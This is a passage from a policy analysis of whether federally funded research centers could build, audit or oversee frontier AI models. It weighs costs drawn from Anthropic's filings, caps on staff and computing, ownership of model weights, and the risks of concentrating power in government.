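The congressional ban on new defense centers would not block the proposed AI center, but setting it up would be slow. MITRE's cybersecurity center took 17 months from the first public notice to the contract, which FAS considers a long time in AI. The 2025 rewrite of the FAR would not speed this up much, since it keeps the 90-day wait.

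The main rival proposal is to expand the government's own office, CAISI. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls for a "CAISI+" that would test advanced models, fund basic research and coordinate the response to an AI emergency. It would get special hiring authority, competitive pay and a small, highly secure computing cluster for handling developers' models. FAS treats an expanded CAISI as a complement to its proposed laboratory. But if Congress granted the hiring authority and the pay, the strongest reason for also creating a center would largely disappear. The remaining reason would be the center's independence from officials whose policies its findings might embarrass, and the record at other centers suggests that this independence depends heavily on the sponsor.

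### Proposals to build frontier systems

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) attributes the growing interest in such a project mainly to security concerns. It concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer, so the government itself might have to protect the research.

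A Manhattan Project for AI could well involve a center. The original project created Los Alamos, which the University of California ran under contract. But it is not clear from the comparison alone who would employ the researchers, own the model or decide who could use it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes some of the missing controls. The project would have to stop when it reached set levels of risk, and technical staff as well as leaders could order an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the developers would have to make a positive case that it was safe. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block the training of new models, which is much more power than Lincoln Laboratory's advisory board has.

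The closest thing in current law to a center for frontier AI is a provision of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. According to Wentz, it gives the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 for its laboratories to work with industry on "transformational artificial intelligence models", including self-improving ones. FAS estimates that training an industry-scale model from scratch costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so the appropriation might pay for several such models or only part of one, depending on their size.

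The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University, proposed a broader public role. Its paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, called for "publicly-provided, -owned and -operated layers in the AI tech stack", as quoted in Lockwood's notes of the same title. These layers would include cloud computing, data and model development. The group also wanted the government to regulate private AI companies like utilities, to encourage competition and prevent abuses of power. A body that the government operated itself would not be a center.

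In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), Lockwood asked what would stop AI companies from moving to countries without such regulation. If they needed only space, power, cooling and money, he wrote, several places might attract them. This is a serious objection to the utility rules, but a much weaker one to a public laboratory, which would only add one more developer.

*Soft Nationalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions the Manhattan Project comparison. It argues that a wholesale government takeover is unrealistic because the industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and that officials will instead increase their control step by step. A center that competed with private developers would have to match their spending every year through appropriations. The industry's scale matters less for a center that tests models, which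 would need access to the companies' models but much less money.

### An opening for an evaluator

Frontier developers already let the government test some models before release. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the industry's work with CAISI among the foundations for a national law. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency has a key role in a newer voluntary testing program and wants access to "all" models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part.

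In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX went further and agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of the underlying accord as "nonbinding".

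A center would have some advantages as an auditor. An auditor will need access to several developers' unreleased models, much as the Aerospace Corporation needs rival manufacturers' designs, and a center would not compete with the developers. Private evaluators can lose their neutrality through business ties to developers. In 2025 the government's AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, chose Scale AI to help develop tests that developers could use voluntarily (Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*). Scale also sold training data to AI developers, and a few months later Meta bought 49 percent of it.

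But a new center could not be ready for the first audits, and the existing ones are not well suited to the work. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, while a center takes its assignments and most of its money from a sponsor. Defense centers are not allowed to do commercial work. A civilian center could audit a developer only if its sponsor allowed the work and private firms could not provide it. The second condition will be harder to argue once six large companies are paying private firms for audits.

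An agency could more naturally pay a center to check the auditors' methods and repeat some of their tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed rules that could support this. Its August 2026 blueprint calls for minimum federal safety standards, independent assurance that developers meet them, and government access to information about the models companies use internally (ARI, 2026). Without such a law, a developer could stop cooperating at any time, leaving the center with no unreleased models to test.

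## Could a frontier AI developer operate under these rules?

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) rules for centers allow them to train frontier AI models. But a developer that became a center would have to give up most of its customers, and the government would have to replace tens of billions of dollars a year in lost income. No agency has applied these rules to a frontier developer, so predictions of their effects have to be based on their wording and the record of older centers.

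### Whether the government needs one

To found a center, an agency must show that existing sources cannot effectively meet its need. An agency that wanted only a very capable model would probably fail this test, because several companies sell such models. A need for secrecy alone would not be enough to pass, since Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's models on its own supercomputer for national security research.

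A narrower need might justify a center. Companies have little commercial reason to train a model that only one customer may use, or to devote much of their computing to safety research that would mainly help their rivals, so an agency could build a center's mission around such work. But companies could respond to the public notices by offering to do the work under an ordinary contract, and the agency would have to explain why those offers didn't meet its need.

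Aerospace was about 35 years old before critics could point to a commercial industry able to do much of its work. A new AI center would face the objection from its first day that commercial companies can do much of its work.

The agency also needs enough expertise to judge the center's work, which could be difficult. In the fall of 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks there, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and interviewed about 15 employees. They also reviewed internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of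 the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it.

A sponsor could rely more on the center's reports about itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Energy Department has increasingly done this since 2002, checking information that its laboratories collect instead of approving individual actions. In 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration urged caution because the laboratories' self-monitoring systems varied in quality and the department needed to verify that they caught problems early. An AI developer's sponsor would need staff who could tell when the developer's reports were wrong.

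### The appropriation that would replace its customers

Anthropic's filings for its 2026 share offering allow a rough estimate of the cost. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year (AP, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). About half of that, $17.0 billion, came in the third quarter (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). MITRE's defense center, the Defense Department's largest, spent $1.4 billion of federal research money in all of fiscal 2024. Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter was about four times that annual amount.

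Computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the computing went to research and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The size of the appropriation depends on how much of the company the government wants to keep:

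| What the government would pay for | Basis | Cost per year | Multiple of MITRE's defense center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, except for customers | Two-thirds of first-half computing costs, doubled | $12 billion | 8 |
| The whole company, except computing for customers | First-half operating costs minus a third of computing, doubled | $28 billion | 20 |
| All of the company's revenue | Third-quarter revenue, times four | $68 billion | 47 |
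| Computing and infrastructure commitments due within a year | The company's own figure | $70 billion | 49 |

Replacing all of Anthropic's commercial income would therefore take about $68 billion a year, or about 8 percent of the fiscal 2026 defense appropriations act. A center without customers would need less, because it would not have to run models for them. The $28 billion estimate is a better guide to what a center would cost if it kept all the research, though it still includes sales staff. That amount is nearly as much as the federal government spent on research at all 41 centers in fiscal 2024.

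It is probably also too low by now. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, although $2 billion of that was a noncash charge for matching employees' donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A smaller center could train fewer models for much less money, but it might not stay at the frontier.

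These figures exclude the price of the company itself. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the share offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, almost twice the amount in the defense act. The government would not have to buy the company if its owners agreed to convert it, but investors had just bought about $93.5 billion of stock, based on the share count and price that Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20. They would presumably want compensation for the profits they gave up.

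### Bids, customers and a commercial arm

The competition ban would keep an AI center from bidding against ordinary companies to supply models to federal agencies. If the Department of Veterans Affairs invited offers for a system to summarize medical records, the center could not bid. Its sponsor could still assign it a similar job directly, and companies would object, as they have to direct awards to MITRE.

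A different rule covers sales to private customers, and it lets the sponsor decide what outside work a center may do. The Defense Department allows its centers no commercial work. A civilian sponsor could permit some, but Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to Rijo. No sponsor could review them one at a time. It would have to give general permission, which would make the center much like an ordinary company with extra privileges.

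It is unclear whether the ban on quantity production would apply to a frontier AI developer. The ban was written with hardware in mind, and training a model produces a single piece of software. Running that model for millions of people looks more like production, though it involves no manufacturing. A cautious sponsor would ask Congress for explicit permission.

A developer could avoid most of these problems by using the exemption for parent companies. It could put its government work in a separate unit and keep selling to everyone else, as Honeywell does while a subsidiary runs Sandia. The government would pay only for the unit. The Energy Department could sponsor such a center, but the Defense Department could not, because it accepts only nonprofits and educational institutions as operators.

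Keeping an AI unit separate from its parent company would be harder than keeping Sandia separate from Honeywell, because Honeywell has no commercial market for what Sandia's weapons designers know. A training method that worked on a classified problem might work just as well in a commercial chatbot, and an engineer could take it to a new job without copying any files. The FAR restricts how the center itself uses privileged information, but a sponsor would need additional terms to restrict the parent, such as a waiting period before staff could move to commercial projects.

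### Builders as judges of their rivals

An AI center that built its own models could not credibly test other developers' models or advise agencies on which to buy. Testing an unreleased model thoroughly may require information about how its developer trained it. Google or OpenAI would then have to give that information to people working on a competing model. TRW and Hughes raised the same objection when Aerospace planned to merge with SAIC.

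Nonprofit status would not solve this. A center that found commercial models to be as good as its own would give its sponsor a reason not to renew its agreement. Its researchers might still report the result honestly, but an agency choosing between models would have good reason to want a second opinion.

A developer's owners and suppliers create further conflicts. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud services, so it could hardly give an agency neutral advice on choosing a cloud provider. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its nonvoting shares as mainly "strategic business partners". Many employees also own stock.

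According to the same document, a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and an entity owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people it affects. A center must operate in the public interest and be free of organizational conflicts of interest. It would help that the trust's members are supposed to be financially disinterested, but the company would still have a duty to consider its shareholders' interests. Converting the whole company into a center would probably require a new charter.

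### A cap that counts people

Congress's caps on technical staff at the Defense Department's centers are based on the assumption that a center's output depends mainly on its people. A frontier developer's output also depends on computing power, and increasingly on AI systems that do part of the research.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On those figures, AI adds about 0.7 years of progress, measured at the old pace, to every year of work, and a cap on staff would not count any of that added progress.

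The estimate is uncertain. METR's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Even the low figures would mean that a fixed staff cap gets looser over time. The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Congress could try to tighten the cap to compensate, but it would need a reliable way to convert AI's work into staff-years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI R&D abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

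A staff cap could even encourage automation. A center that had reached its limit could run more AI agents instead of hiring.

Congress could cap computing as well. It could not simply add computing to the existing ceiling, because at its first-half rate Anthropic would have used up the fiscal 2026 limit for all ten defense centers in about two months. A separate cap would need its own unit, and each possible unit leaves a different way around it:

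| What Congress could cap | What the cap would restrain | How a center could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on computing | The size of the whole program | Buy cheaper or more efficient chips |
| Chips or electric power at the center | How fast it could train models on site | Rent computing elsewhere |
| Calculations in one training run | The size of the largest run | Divide the work into several runs |
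| Calculations for all research in a year | Total research, including work by AI agents | Record research as service to users |

A yearly limit on research calculations comes closest to the idea behind the staff-year, since it covers the work whether a person or an AI system directs it. Its main weakness is that it depends on separating research from service. Anthropic's filing suggests that developers can estimate the split, though auditors would have to check it. The limit would also have to include rented machines, because a developer can add substantial capacity outside its long-term contracts. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026.

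Congress could set a smaller cap on any single training run within the yearly total, as it does for study centers within the defense ceiling. The sponsor would then have to approve an exception before the center trained a much larger model, and that decision would be a natural time for a safety review.

Like the staff cap, a computing cap would force the sponsor to set priorities, such as choosing between training a new model and letting more agencies use the current one. It would also share a weakness with the staff cap, because better methods get more out of the same number of calculations. A cap on one public center would not slow its private rivals. If the center fell behind them, the next comprehensive review might well find that it was no longer needed.

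### Pay and the five-year term

Pay would be a serious obstacle, though not an absolute one. The federal limit on reimbursed pay allows narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers, and a center may pay more from other income. But a developer that had given up its customers would have little other income, and a nonprofit could not offer shares. The easiest way to match industry pay would be for a unit inside a company to pay its researchers partly in the parent's stock. That would give them a financial interest in how the parent's products compared with others, which is the conflict the wall was supposed to prevent.

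The five-year limit on sponsoring agreements is short for an organization that has to reserve computing far in advance. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo. A center could not responsibly sign such contracts unless its sponsor agreed to take them over if the agreement was not renewed.

Five years is a very long time for oversight. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. On November 2 Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. On November 10, less than four months after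 July 15, it announced that it had met that definition, based on what it expected from future models.

The FAR limits how long an agreement can last but does not prevent more frequent reviews. A sponsor could keep the five-year agreement and also require a review before any training run much larger than earlier ones, or whenever a model reached a specified level of ability.

### Who would own the model weights

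A sponsoring agreement has to settle who owns a center's assets when the relationship ends. At an AI center, the most valuable asset might be a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The FAR's rules for centers do not mention weights. Other contract clauses can give the government rights to use software and data, but the government's right to use a model does not prevent someone else from keeping a copy.

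Unlike a building, a model can be held by two parties at once, so an agency that closes a center and takes its newest model must decide whether the operator can keep a copy. If the operator keeps one, it will have a frontier model and no sponsor. If it must delete every copy, the agency will need its own computers, engineers and security to run the model safely.

The problem is worse for a unit inside a company. The unit might start with the company's commercial model and train it further on classified data. The company would have a strong claim to the original model and the government to what the training added, but the finished weights would combine both. If the company kept the weights, it would hold something derived from classified data, but if the government took them, it would also be taking the core of a commercial product.

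The precedents conflict, since Aerospace's charter favored the government if the center closed and RAND's favored a private foundation. An automatic transfer to the government would be the clearest rule for a model that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. But it would also let an agency obtain a model by closing a center that had objected to how the agency wanted to use it.

An agreement could reduce these risks by naming the owner of each model and its unfinished versions, limiting who may hold copies, and specifying whether the operator may use a model to train its successor. It could also require an outside body to approve any use of a model after a closure. But a sponsor could decline to renew those terms, so the most important ones would be safer in a statute.

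### Four possible designs

The rules would work very differently depending on which organization became the center:

| Design | What the rules would control | What they would miss | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole developer as a center | Its mission, customers and outside work; its disclosures to the sponsor | The amount of computing; how the government uses the models | $28 billion to $68 billion a year, and owners who would want compensation |
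| A walled-off unit inside a company, like Sandia | The unit's projects, data and staff conflicts | The parent's own frontier models and commercial releases | Keeping knowledge and weights on the right side of the wall |
| A nonprofit that tests and advises but does not build, like Aerospace | The tester's independence from developers and its handling of their secrets | What developers build and release | No law that guarantees access to unreleased models |
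| A university affiliated center | Its mission and its long-term tie to a defense sponsor | Ties to companies through its other contracts | Too little computing, and secrecy on a university campus |

The nonprofit tester fits the rules best, because it would need secrets from rival companies but would not compete with them. It would be affordable if it were about the size of the proposed National AI Laboratory. But a frontier developer could ignore its advice unless a law or contract gave that advice some force.

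A unit inside a company is the most practical of the four for building models, because the government would not have to replace the company's revenue. It might suit a narrow task, such as adapting a commercial model to nuclear weapons research. It would do little to control the developer, since the most capable models would probably come from the part of the company outside the rules.

A university affiliated center would have more freedom than either to take outside contracts, so it could test models from a company that funded its other research. The best-funded of these centers received $963 million in fiscal 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. That would have paid for about 20 days of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026. Such a center could study models and train small ones, but it could not build frontier systems on anything like its present budget.

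Turning a whole developer into a center would give the government the most control, but that design is the hardest to justify under the need test. The FAR treats a center as a way to meet a research need, and here the government would mainly gain authority over the developer. Congress could restrain a developer more directly through regulation, without having to fund it.

### What it would mean for safety

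A developer with a steady appropriation would have less reason to hurry. Commercial developers compete on price as well as ability. According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. A company facing that competition may lose customers if it holds back a model for more testing, a risk a federally funded center would avoid as long as its sponsor was willing to wait.

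Much of the interest in a government AI project comes from fear of falling behind China, and a sponsoring agency with that fear could press for speed as hard as any investor. Public funding can also be unsteady, as MITRE and Aerospace found in the 1990s.

Fuller disclosure is a more dependable benefit. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR extensive access but kept the right to redact anything not public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material "could accelerate other AI developers." A center would have to disclose its affairs to its sponsor. But the public might learn no more than it does now, because the center would have to disclose only to the sponsor, which could classify what it received.

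The main argument against the idea is that it would concentrate power in the government. A sponsoring agency could end up with the only copies of a frontier model. If the agency wanted to use that model for mass surveillance, few people outside it would know, and secrecy rules would bind most of those who did. A center that refused its only sponsor could lose all its funding, while a private company can refuse a government customer and survive on its other customers. For example, the Pentagon's plan to move its classified work off Anthropic's models did not stop the company's share offering two months later.

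Researchers at a federally funded center who found a danger in their own model would have little protection. METR could publish its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold because METR was a separate organization, took no payment from Anthropic, and had the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings. At a center, the sponsor would normally review such a report before release. The plan to break up the atmospheric research center also shows that a sponsoring agreement may offer little protection when the government dislikes the research. Publication rights and an outside evaluator with its own funding would help, but the sponsor would still control the center's budget.

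The government could get much of the benefit of disclosure without these drawbacks. Congress could require private developers to show an agency the evidence that Anthropic showed METR, and leave them to find their own customers. Creating an AI center without giving its sponsor more power would be much harder, because the arrangement itself gives the sponsor control over the center.
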